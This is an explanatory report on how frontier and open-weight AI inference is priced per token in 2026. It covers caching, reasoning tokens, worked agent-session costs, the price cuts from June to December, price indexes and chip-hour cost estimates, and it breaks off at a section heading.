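# Token prices for frontier AI services and the economics of switching to cheaper open-weight models

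## Tokens, paid AI services and models that users can run themselves

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, which sets the values of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the program replies to a request. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it requires powerful machines for every request.

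Selling inference has become a large industry since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so buyers can use these closed models only through the developer or its licensed partners. Businesses that build them into their own software mostly pay by the token, a small unit of text. Other developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, publish the weights, and anyone with suitable machines can download and run these open-weight models within the terms of their licences. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, and in practice the very best are closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking from 1 September 2026 in which the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open.

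A business with a growing token bill has a reason to look at open-weight models. The potential gain depends on how it buys inference now and which of two different changes it is considering.

### What a token is

A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English. Anthropic's *Pricing* page gives the same rule and lists an average web page as roughly 2,500 tokens.

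Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, and software splits text to fit it. Capital letters, leading spaces and the language of the text can all change the split. The same paragraph may therefore contain more tokens for one model than for another, so a price per million tokens does not always buy the same amount of text. OpenAI warns that a model with a lower price per token can cost more for a given task, because it splits the text into more tokens or writes more to reach the answer.

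### How a model answers a request

A company's software usually reaches a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), a standard way for one program to send requests to another. The request contains a prompt, which includes the user's question and whatever the application adds, such as standing instructions, documents or the earlier conversation. The provider's machines then do two different kinds of work.

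In the reading phase, called prefill, the machines process the whole prompt in one pass. They can handle its tokens in parallel, according to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026). This pass produces the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results that the writing phase uses. In the writing phase, called decode, the model produces one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass because it depends on the tokens before it. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes about 500 passes, while a prompt of 500 tokens takes one. During decode, the processors also spend most of their time waiting for weights and cached results from memory rather than doing arithmetic, according to *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026).

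Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions that an application sends every time. If the provider has kept the key-value cache for that text, it can load the cache instead of repeating the computation. This is called prefix caching, and it is why providers can charge a separate price for reused input.

### What the provider meters

The provider's software counts tokens as it handles them, so the provider can keep a separate tally for each kind of work. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses records from Microsoft's cloud and the token marketplace OpenRouter, lists four tallies: input, output, reasoning, and cached input. It attributes the usual order of prices to the work involved. Output costs more than input because each output token takes its own pass through the model, and cache reads (input that the provider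 has already processed and reuses) cost least because they skip most of the computation.

Many recent models write out intermediate working, called reasoning tokens, before they answer, and the user sees a summary of it or nothing at all. The two largest sellers, OpenAI and Anthropic, charge for reasoning tokens as ordinary output, although Demirer and colleagues describe them as the most expensive per unit. Reasoning is expensive with these sellers because of the number of tokens it uses. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide prints a sample usage record with 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens, of which 312 were reasoning. The customer pays for all 348 output tokens, though only about 36 of them, perhaps two dozen words, made up the answer. Buyers can turn down a setting that influences how much the model reasons, but neither they nor the provider can say in advance exactly how many tokens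 a request will use.

The input is also larger than what the user typed. It includes a description of each tool that the model may use, the formatting that marks who said what, and any search results that come back during a task. On Anthropic's service, the standard set of tools for operating a web browser adds about 6,600 tokens to a request.

The same guide shows how caching appears in the usage figures. A program sends the first 10,000 characters of a novel with a question, and the service stores 3,546 tokens, well above the 2,500 predicted by the rough rule of four characters per token. A second question about the same text reads those 3,546 tokens from the cache. Before the third question, the program changes the reasoning setting. That setting is part of the prompt, so the stored results no longer match, and the service has to process and store the whole passage again. Two customers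 who send identical documents to the same model can therefore pay quite different amounts.

Customers have to take most of this counting on trust. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways, and only the provider sees which sequence the model produced. In the paper's example, a model writes "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens and a dishonest provider reports seven. The paper shows that providers have an opportunity and an incentive to overreport tokens, but not that any provider does so. It also presents a statistical test that caught simulated cheating within about 70 answers while keeping the rate of false accusations below 5%. To run the test, an auditor needs the model's probabilities for each next token. Anyone can compute these for an open-weight model, but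 the developer of a closed model would have to grant access.

### Who sells what

Demirer and colleagues sort the sellers into three layers. Model developers train the models. Inference providers own or rent the machines and answer requests. Gateways, called aggregators in the study, pass requests on to many models, giving customers one connection and one bill.

Some companies operate in more than one layer. Google develops models and runs a cloud. Anthropic sells its Claude models directly and through Amazon's and Google's clouds, which run the models and bill the customer. In another arrangement, Anthropic runs the service but the charge appears on the customer's Amazon bill, so buyers can't always tell from an invoice which company ran the model.

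The important sellers of open-weight models are third-party hosts, companies such as Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten, Groq and Cerebras that run the models and sell access per token. Hosts need no cooperation from a model's developer beyond the licence. The number of inference providers on OpenRouter rose from 27 in early 2025 to 90 by the end of that year, and some models had more than 20 sellers at once. Hosts of the same model compete on price, speed and reliability. A closed model has only the sellers its developer allows, which Demirer and colleagues think helps keep its price higher and steadier.

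OpenRouter is also the best-known gateway. It can route a request for an open-weight model to whichever host is cheapest or fastest, and in late 2025 it charged a fee of about 5%. The payments company Stripe bought it in August 2026 for $7.5 billion (Gillin 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Using an intermediary makes the bill harder to check. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that when an automated agent works through a broker, many calls occur after the user has given permission, and a bill can count one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. They propose that providers sign a receipt for each call.

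Models described as "open" come with different licence terms. In a May 2026 statement, the G7 digital ministers reserved "Open Weights AI" for models whose licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them without restriction. They proposed "Weights Available AI" for models whose weights are public but whose licence limits, for example, commercial use or use in some countries. People commonly call both kinds "open-weight", so a buyer has to read the licence before assuming that a model is free to deploy. Models of either kind may also come without their training data. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the usual definition of open source.

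### Four ways to obtain a model's output

| Way | What the buyer pays for | Who runs the model | What the buyer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | A regular fee per person, usually with limits on use | The developer or a software company | Little beyond the settings of the product |
| Closed model's API | Tokens | The developer or a licensed cloud | The model, within that seller's range |
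| Open-weight model, per token | Tokens | The developer or any third-party host | The model and the host |
| Self-hosting an open-weight model | Machines, bought or rented by the hour, and the staff to run them | The buyer | Everything the licence permits |

A subscription suits people who use a finished product such as a chatbot, and subscribers may never see a token count. Like most research on token prices, the study by Demirer and colleagues covers only API sales, so its findings may not carry over to a firm that spends mainly on subscriptions.

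Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on machines that the user owns or rents by the hour. The newsletter Invenew bases the distinction on who controls the serving software, so a team that runs that software on rented cloud computers is self-hosting, but a team that reaches a cloud company's managed service through a private network is not. The distinction affects cost because a self-hosting team pays for its machines even when nobody is sending requests.

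### Changing the model and changing the host

A company can switch to an open-weight model without running it on its own servers. If it moves its requests from Claude to an open-weight model at Together AI, it changes its model but still pays by the token, owns no hardware and sends its data to another company's computers. If it later moves the same model onto its own servers, it changes its host. The answers should be about as good as before, but instead of paying for tokens, the company pays for machines and engineers and becomes responsible for breakdowns. The arguments for one change often don't help a company decide on the other.

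Most of the switching that companies and journalists report is a change of model, not a move to self-hosting. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, cites figures from the web company Vercel showing that open-weight models handled 56% of tokens on its gateway in August 2026 but drew 14% of spending. Gateway figures cover requests to hosted models, so they are evidence of movement between models and reveal almost nothing about self-hosting. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that firms will adopt open-weight models faster than they start running them, though the analyst labels this a hypothesis. Falconer (2026), a vice-president at the software company Confluent, argues in the guest article *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that a third-party host is the more realistic path for most enterprises,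 and that self-hosting makes sense for firms with the scale and expertise if AI is core to their business. *Enterprises will deploy inference in-house — if they can* (2026), from the data-centre research group Uptime Institute, expects more appetite for self-hosting. The "if they can" in its title allows for both forecasts, since a firm may want its own machines but lack the people to run them.

Writers who favour open-weight models often treat switching to one as the same thing as running it on one's own machines. The headline of the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), by an employee of the model developer Reflection, holds for a firm that runs the weights on machines it owns. A firm that buys the same model by the token is still renting access, although it can choose its provider. Falconer's article makes a subtler version of this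 mistake. It lists the attractions of control: data stays in-house, the firm can adapt the model, and no vendor can withdraw it. It then says that a third-party host provides the cost and control benefits without the operational burden. A firm that uses a host can still adapt the model; Fireworks says that more than 95% of its traffic comes from models specialised on customers' own data. The firm is also largely protected against withdrawal, because another host can offer the same weights, but its data no longer stays in-house.

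In VentureBeat's September 2026 survey of organisations with at least 100 employees, 27% of those who answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight, or did not know (*VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report*, 2026).

The word "local" is also confusing, because people use it for anything from a laptop to a company's own racks of servers. In the common 16-bit format, each billion parameters takes up 2 gigabytes of memory. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on a well-equipped laptop. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need about 5,600 gigabytes, which means a group of specialised servers. Developers can shrink models by storing the numbers less precisely, which loses some quality, but the largest open-weight models still don't fit on a laptop. Most open-weight models near the top of the rankings are far too big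 for the hardware that "local" suggests, so readers need to know which model ran on which machine to judge a claim that a local model matches a frontier model.

### The kinds of evidence

Published price lists show sellers' list prices for a token on a given date, though a buyer who gets discounts and reuses cached input often may pay much less. Engineers use the speed and price of the machines to estimate what a token costs to produce, and their estimates suggest how far a price could fall before the seller lost money on each request. Company accounts show whether sellers actually make money, but usually for a whole business rather than one model. Economic theory helps explain why a seller would set prices above cost or charge some customers more than others.

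On the buyers' side, researchers estimate statistically how much more people use when a price falls, and use usage records to trace which models they have moved to. To find out whether the cheaper model did the work as well, they run controlled tests that give both models the same tasks. For a change of host, analysts use break-even calculations to find the time or volume at which owning or renting machines has cost no more than buying tokens. The answer depends heavily on how busy they assume the machines will be. Reports from organisations that have switched come closest to the full expense, including the staff time that the other methods tend to leave out. They are also the most easily biased, since a firm whose migration failed has little reason to write about it.

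## What published price lists charge for and how prices have moved

The main items on most current price lists are new input, cache writes (storing input for reuse), cache reads and output, each with its own rate in dollars per million tokens. The table gives standard rates for the models buyers most often compare, with dates because several are only weeks old. The last column shows what the example session worked through below would cost on each model.

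| Model | Price as of | Input | Cache write | Cache read | Output | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 December 2026 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 | $5.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 December 2026 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 | $3.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 | $6.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 18 November 2026 | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 | $1.50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon | Scheduled from 1 December 2026 | $4 | – | $0.20 | $20 | $2.80 |
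| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | $2 | – | – | $10 | $1.40 to $1.90 (estimate) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | April 2026 launch | $0.14 | – | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.06 |

The Claude rates come from Anthropic. The GPT-6.2 rates come from the software developer Simon Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), except Sol's cache-read rate, which comes from the tracker *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The cache-write rates are calculated as 1.25 times the input rate, which has been OpenAI's rule since GPT-5.6. Google's and Moonshot's prices come from Willison's log *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, and DeepSeek's come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). A dash means the source gives no rate. The Kimi estimate assumes cache reads cost 5 to 10% of the input rate, which is common elsewhere.

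### Line by line

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot all charge five times as much for output as for new input, at least partly because output takes more work to generate. DeepSeek charged only twice as much, so the price gap between Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash is wider for output (71 times) than for input (29 times).

Reasoning tokens are billed as output tokens. According to OpenAI's rate card for large companies, a higher reasoning setting doesn't change the price per token but can change the number of tokens, and so the total cost. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at the "high" setting and 88.71 cents at "max", at the same list price.

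Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input rate for a cache write if the text is stored for five minutes and twice the input rate if it is stored for an hour. Five-minute storage saves money after one read, because a write and a read together cost much less than processing the text twice at the full input rate. One-hour storage saves money after two reads. OpenAI promises to keep stored text for at least 30 minutes. It doesn't charge for cache writes in Codex, its coding tool, though the same model can have a write charge elsewhere.

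Cache reads used to cost a tenth of the input price almost everywhere, and for most Claude models they still do. The share is lower on the newest models, at 5% for Opus 5.5 and both GPT-6.2 models and 2.5% for Fable 5.2. DeepSeek charged 2% in April. Fable 5.2 costs the same as Opus 5.5 for cache reads and twice as much for everything else on the price list.

### The example session

An example shows how much each line of a price list matters. Suppose an agent, a program that has a model work through a task in many steps, makes 50 calls to finish a job. Each call adds 4,000 tokens to the conversation, including the model's last reply and any file or search result that came back, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in return. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program sends the whole conversation every time. The second call rereads 4,000 tokens and the fiftieth rereads 196,000,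 for a total of 4.9 million over the job. In round figures, the job uses 5 million cache-read tokens, 200,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens.

That is about 105,000 tokens per call. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports an average of 86,200 tokens per agentic request in October, so the example is longer than average but not unusual. The number of tokens reread grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, so a job with 100 such calls would reread nearly 20 million tokens, four times as many as in the example.

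At Opus 5.5's rates, the cache reads cost $1.00, the new input $0.80 and the output $1.00, for a total of $2.80. Without caching, the 5.2 million input tokens would cost $20.80 at $4 per million, and the total would be $21.80.

The $2.80 figure is slightly too low because the program must store text before it can reread it. Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to store new input, against $4 to read it without storing it, which raises the total to $3.00. The worked example on Anthropic's price page also leaves out this charge. With one-hour storage, the job costs $3.60. The extra 60 cents may be worth paying if a person has to approve steps along the way, because the five-minute cache could expire during the wait. If it expires just before the last call, storing 196,000 tokens again costs $0.98, instead of $0.04 to read them from the cache.

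The same tokens would have cost $0.056 at DeepSeek V4 Flash's launch prices, less than a fiftieth of the Opus 5.5 bill. This comparison assumes that both models need the same number of tokens and produce equally valuable work, and neither assumption is likely to hold. It also uses April prices, and DeepSeek has since released V4.1 of the model.

Two cheap models with the same headline prices can cost different amounts for the same job. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 both list at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Haiku's rates rise fivefold for any request with a prompt above 100,000 tokens, and the example session passes that threshold halfway through. Luna's threshold is 272,000 tokens, which the session never reaches. The session costs about $0.10 on Luna and about $0.35 on Haiku.

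### Does a cheaper cache cut the bill by three quarters?

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the same input and output prices as Fable 5 but cut the price of cache reads from $1 to $0.25. Woolf, a blogger who follows model prices, argued that this made the model 70 to 75% cheaper to use. He reasoned that cache reads make up 96 to 99% of "total token expenditure" when agents write code.

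The saving is 75% of the share of the bill spent on cache reads. In the example session, cache reads are 95% of the tokens but only $5.00 of a $10.00 bill at Fable 5's rates, because each output token costs as much as 50 cache-read tokens. Cutting the cache-read price by 75% lowers the bill to $6.25, a saving of 38%.

One day of real usage supports this. When Fable 5 came out in June, Willison published his token counts for the day: 57.6 million cache reads, 769,300 cache writes, 64,400 uncached input tokens and 300,900 output tokens. At Fable 5's list rates, these tokens cost $82.91, almost exactly the total on his dashboard. Cache reads were 98% of the tokens and 69% of the cost. The same usage would have cost $39.70 at Fable 5.1's rates, or 52% less.

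Woolf's range of 96 to 99% is probably a share of tokens, not of spending. With four new input tokens for each output token, as in the example, that range gives savings of roughly 41 to 62%. Saving 70% would require cache reads to make up about 99.6% of all tokens. A cut of around half for heavy agent users is still very large, given that input and output prices did not change. Woolf is right that cache prices deserve more attention than they get.

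Other kinds of work rely far less on cache reads. Artificial Analysis, which tests models and publishes what the tests cost, spent $2,407 running its benchmark on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to figures Willison reproduces. Cache reads accounted for $264 of that (11%), reasoning for $815, and cache writes for $897.

### Discounts and surcharges

Customers who can wait for results pay less. Anthropic halves input and output prices for work sent through its batch service, which handles large volumes of requests without an immediate reply, and OpenAI's price page also has tables at exactly half the standard rates. The discount suits a job such as classifying a million documents overnight, but it's little use for the example session, where every call depends on the result of the one before.

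Some providers charge more for faster output. Anthropic's fast mode produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the price, which would raise the cost of the example session on Opus 5.5 from $3.00 to $6.00. OpenAI also charges double for its fast mode, and six times the standard rate for "ultrafast". Moonshot sells a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast for twice the price, with no increase for cache reads.

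Some models cost more per token when the prompt is long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a limit of 922,000 input tokens per request, but above 272,000 OpenAI doubles its input and cache rates and charges one and a half times as much for output. Anthropic charges its standard rate for prompts of up to a million tokens on its larger current models, with Haiku the exception. A buyer who compares the two companies on a short test could easily choose the more expensive one for long documents.

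Both companies add 10% for processing that must stay in a particular region, such as the United States. They also charge $10 per thousand web searches, plus the price of the tokens in the search results. Running a search on every call of the example session would add $0.50, not counting those tokens. Surcharges multiply, so the same session on Opus 5.5 in fast mode with US-only processing would cost $6.60.

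Meta offers an unusual discount to customers who let it use their data to improve its products. In August 2026 it listed its coding model Muse Spark 1.2 at $1.25 for input and $4.25 for output, or $0.10 and $0.20 with the discount.

### Subscriptions and their limits

Sellers rarely express a subscription's allowance in tokens. As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic's plan page lists allowances as multiples of the Pro plan's weekly limit, with Max at five times and Ultra at ten. Subscribers on Max and Ultra may use at most half of their weekly limit on Fable. Calculating a price per token from these limits requires knowing how much a given person uses.

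In June 2026 Willison, a heavy user, estimated that his monthly use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's services would cost about $1,000 each at API prices, while he paid each company $100. He also noted that larger companies could no longer buy these plans. His estimate shows how generous the allowance can be for a programmer who uses all of it, but not what a typical subscriber gets. Someone who uses a $100 plan for a few short chats a week pays far more per token than the API rate.

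At list price, $100 buys roughly 33 of the example sessions on Opus 5.5 or 20 on Fable 5.2. A $100 monthly plan saves money for anyone who would run more than that in a month, if its allowance covers them. In June, the break-even point on Fable 5 was ten sessions. Falling API prices weaken the case for subscribing unless allowances grow too, and Woolf says the recent cuts also apply to the companies' coding tools on subscription plans.

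Sellers can change a subscription's usage allowance without changing its monthly price, and a price index built on API rates would miss such changes. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions, postponed the date more than once, and in July made the model a permanent part of the Max plan. OpenAI temporarily lifted one of its usage limits the same month. In April, GitHub tightened limits on its coding assistant Copilot and paused sign-ups for individual plans because agents were using far more computing than the plans were designed for.

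In October 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI began giving subscribers on the $100, $200 and $500 plans monthly API credits equal to the plan's price, which expire if unused. The subscription is now nearly free for anyone who would have bought those tokens anyway. Large companies are moving toward paying ordinary token prices. OpenAI's enterprise rate card prices even chat messages by the token, and it listed GPT-6 Sol at the same input and output rates as the API.

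### The price cuts of June to December 2026

Woolf's timeline, Willison's log and the companies' pages show the same main changes to OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. The last column gives the cost of the example session, using five-minute cache writes for the Claude models.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input / output / cache read | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 / $1.00 | $10.00 |
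| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $5.25 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 / $6 / $0.10 | $1.05 |
| 30 June | Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $2.00 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $5.00 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | $0.21 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, new price | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | $4.00 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | $6.25 |
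| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 / $1.00 | $10.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 | $3.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $2.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 | $0.10 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.10 | $1.50 |
| Early November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 / $0.20 | $5.00 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 / $0.40 | $6.00 |

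Most of these cuts arrived with a new model, so buyers had to switch versions to get the lower price. OpenAI's cuts to Luna on 30 July and Sol on 21 August are exceptions, because they applied to models customers were already using. OpenAI offered the Sol price as a promotion lasting at least until 21 November. The price of Anthropic's cheapest tier fell as steeply as OpenAI's. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 for input and $5 for output, and Haiku 5.5 arrived in the autumn at a tenth of both prices. The sellers gave cheaper inference as one reason for the cuts. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited better inference and caching for its September prices.

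Chinese developers cut prices earlier. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026), a Chinese state media report from 17 June, says that DeepSeek cut the price of its larger V4-Pro model by 75% in late May and that Tencent's cloud was halving its rates for another developer's model. It says these cuts followed price rises earlier in the year.

OpenAI's main models also rose in price before they fell. Its enterprise rate card still lists the older GPT-5.2 at $1.75 for input, $14 for output and $0.175 for cache reads, so the example session would cost about $1.93. GPT-5.5 and then GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 for input and $30 for output. With GPT-6.2 Sol, the session costs $1.50. That is 71% less than in June but only 22% less than with GPT-5.2, though GPT-6.2 Sol is a much better model.

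Several other prices rose or started high. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July and charged $3 for input and $15 for output on its own API. Most of the seven providers on OpenRouter charged the same. Claude Sonnet 5, a closed model in the middle of Anthropic's range, cost $2 and $10 at the time, so Kimi K3 was 50% more expensive per token. Anthropic had announced the Sonnet 5 price as an introductory offer ending on 31 August, after which it would have matched Kimi K3's, but on 10 August Anthropic made the lower price permanent. Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, came out in October at $2 and $10.

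When Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon at $2 and $10, it announced that both prices would double on 1 December. Its cheaper model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, costs $1.50 and $7.50, 15 times the price of Luna or Haiku.

A new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can also raise the cost of processing the same text while list prices stay the same. Willison found that Sonnet 5 splits an English document into 1.42 times as many tokens as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, a file of computer code into 1.27 times as many, and Chinese text into almost the same number. The list price for input fell by a third, from $3 for Sonnet 4.6 to $2 for Sonnet 5, but the saving on the same text is about 5% for English, 15% for the code file and nearly a third for Chinese.

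### Prices at constant capability

The longest price series track the price of a given level of performance rather than of a particular model. A researcher picks a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and finds the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Demirer and colleagues did this with scores from Artificial Analysis and found that the price of 2023's state-of-the-art performance had fallen about a thousandfold by late 2025. Over two to three years, that is a 10- to 30-fold drop each year.

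Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had made a similar calculation in March 2025. It found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. A single figure for the fall in AI prices therefore means little unless the benchmark and score are specified.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant, which they interpret as a sign that buyers want better models. The two findings are compatible because a firm could pay almost nothing for 2023-level capability, but most firms moved to better models. Similarly, in 2026, a buyer who stayed in Anthropic's cheapest tier saw prices fall by 90%, while one who moved from Opus 4.8 to the new Fable 5 in June began paying twice as much per token.

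Their third result is that open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark score. But open-weight models handled less than 30% of the tokens in the study. Demirer and colleagues infer that closed models differ in ways the scores miss, since it's otherwise hard to see why so many buyers would pay ten times as much. The 90% figure is therefore better read as the price gap at a given benchmark score than as the saving from switching.

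The figure is also from 2025, and the autumn price cuts have changed the comparison. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for each of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Moonshot's price for Kimi was then 80% below the prices of Fable 5.1 and Astra, 50% below that of Opus 5.5 and no lower than Argon's. Among small models, GPT-6 Luna's input price is now lower than DeepSeek V4 Flash's was at launch, and Flash costs 44% less than Luna on the example session.

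### How the choice of index changes the result

Combining four prices into one index requires choosing a mix of tokens, and the choice has a large effect on the result. The table applies four measures to the same price changes. The last column uses the token counts from Willison's day with Fable 5, which give cache reads more weight than the example session does.

| Change of model | Fall in input price | Fall in output price | Fall on the example session | Fall on Willison's day |
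|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0% | 38% | 52% |
| Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | 20% | 20% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 20% | 20% | 40% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) to GPT-6.1 Sol | 60% | 67% | 71% | 75% |

Fable 5.1 left the average of input and output prices unchanged, but it roughly halved the bill for a company whose agents reread long conversations all day. An index based on that average was reasonable when people mostly typed questions into a chat window, but it does not capture this saving.

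The choice of models affects a price index just as much. An index of flagship models would have jumped in June, when Anthropic began selling Fable 5 at twice the price of its Opus models. An index of the cheapest tier would have fallen by about 90% between June and October. An index weighted by use also moves when customers switch models, even if no seller changes a price.

Most published series compare prices at equal benchmark scores but still count the price per token, which ignores how many tokens each model uses. Artificial Analysis accounts for token use by publishing the total cost of running its tests on each model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon had the same list prices for input and output tokens in October, but the tests cost $7,260 on Sonnet 5.5 and $2,407 on Argon. They cost $5,324 on GPT-6 Astra, less than on Sonnet 5.5, even though Astra's list price was five times as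 high. The three models did not all run at the same reasoning setting, which explains some of the difference, but customers would see that difference on their bills too.

The cheapest models can also differ in cost per task when their token prices are the same. Meta's Muse Ember has the same token price as Haiku 5.5 for short prompts, and both scored roughly 34 on Artificial Analysis's index, but Muse Ember cost $0.12 per task and Haiku cost $0.25.

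Token use also changes between versions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results "with fewer output tokens", and this was true of Willison's pelican drawing at the "high" setting, where the cost fell from 18.37 cents with GPT-6 Astra to 11.55 cents. At "max", the cost rose from 63.21 to 88.71 cents despite the 20% cut in the list price. This is only one drawing, but a buyer who expected the bill to fall by 20% could have been badly wrong in either direction.

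### What a list price leaves out

Nobody can work out what a token costs to produce from its list price, because sellers change or split prices for reasons other than the cost of computation. When OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July, it explained that engineering work on the software that runs its models had lowered the cost of serving them by 20%. There may have been other savings, but the price fell four times as far as the only cost reduction OpenAI quantified. Meta has two prices for Muse Spark 1.2, and customers who withhold their data pay more than 12 times as much for input, although running the same model should cost about the same in both cases. Google's Gemini prices doubled on a date fixed in advance.

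List prices are also an unreliable guide to what buyers pay. Anthropic applies negotiated discounts before it sends usage to a customer's cloud bill, and it advertises incentives for large companies that commit to a level of spending, but the terms of both are private. Caching alone can cut the price of the same job on Opus 5.5 from $21.80 to $3.00, and the saving depends on how well the customer's software is written. Willison describes an unofficial market, mainly in China, where resellers pool accounts, some of them opened with free trials or stolen cards, and sell access below list price.

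Average prices from usage records are closer than list prices to what customers pay, though they can differ widely. YipitData, a company that sells market data, found that effective API prices fell only 6% between January and the end of May 2026. OpenRouter reports that its average price per token fell 84% from early January to late November. Both figures could be correct, because most of the large list-price cuts came after May, and over the year OpenRouter's traffic shifted heavily toward agents, which mostly reread cached text.

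## Engineering estimates of what a token costs to produce

Engineers can estimate what an open-weight model costs to run without help from any seller, because they can put the same weights on the same machines and count the tokens. They start from the hourly cost of an accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model, and divide it by the tokens the chip produces in an hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600 × utilisation) × 1,000,000

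Utilisation is the share of a chip's possible output that customers use. A chip that could produce 2,000 tokens a second but averages 200 has a utilisation of 10%.

### The hourly cost of a chip

Suppose an accelerator costs $50,000 and lasts five years, or 43,800 hours. The purchase price comes to $1.14 an hour. If the chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds $0.12 an hour. At 2,000 tokens a second, the chip can produce 7.2 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.18 at full use and $1.75 at 10% use.

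This example leaves out interest, the server that holds the chip, the network equipment that connects it to other chips, the building and staff. A buyer who borrows the $50,000 at 10% interest and repays it over five years pays $1.46 an hour for the chip, not $1.14. The five-year life is also a guess. If better chips make this one uneconomic after three years, the purchase alone costs $1.90 an hour.

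The table shows fuller estimates from *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B300 vs GB300 NVL72 Performance per Dollar* by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. The figures combine a survey of July 2026 market prices with a model of ownership costs, and they apply to the largest cloud companies, which buy in bulk.

| Accelerator | Owner's cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (older generation) | $1.17 |
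| Nvidia B200 | $1.73 |
| Nvidia B300 (B200's successor, with more memory) | $2.26 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (72 linked chips in one rack) | $1.86 |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 (newer rack of 72) | $2.31 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin (newest generation) | $3.61 |
| AMD MI355X | $1.50 |
| Google TPU v7 | $1.03 |
| OpenAI Jalapeño (OpenAI's own chip) | $1.47 |

At the B300's $2.26 an hour, the example chip's tokens cost $0.31 per million at full use and $3.14 at 10%. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* lists a retail rent of $4.25 an hour, which raises the cost per million tokens to $0.59 and $5.90 for a company that rents.

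Rents for the same chip also vary widely. For *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, Patil (2026) paid Microsoft's Azure cloud $6.98 an hour for each H100 on demand, six times what SemiAnalysis estimates the chip costs a large owner. Patil puts the rent for reserved or interruptible machines at 0.3 to 0.7 times the on-demand rate, or roughly $2.10 to $4.90 an hour.

### Why reading costs less than writing

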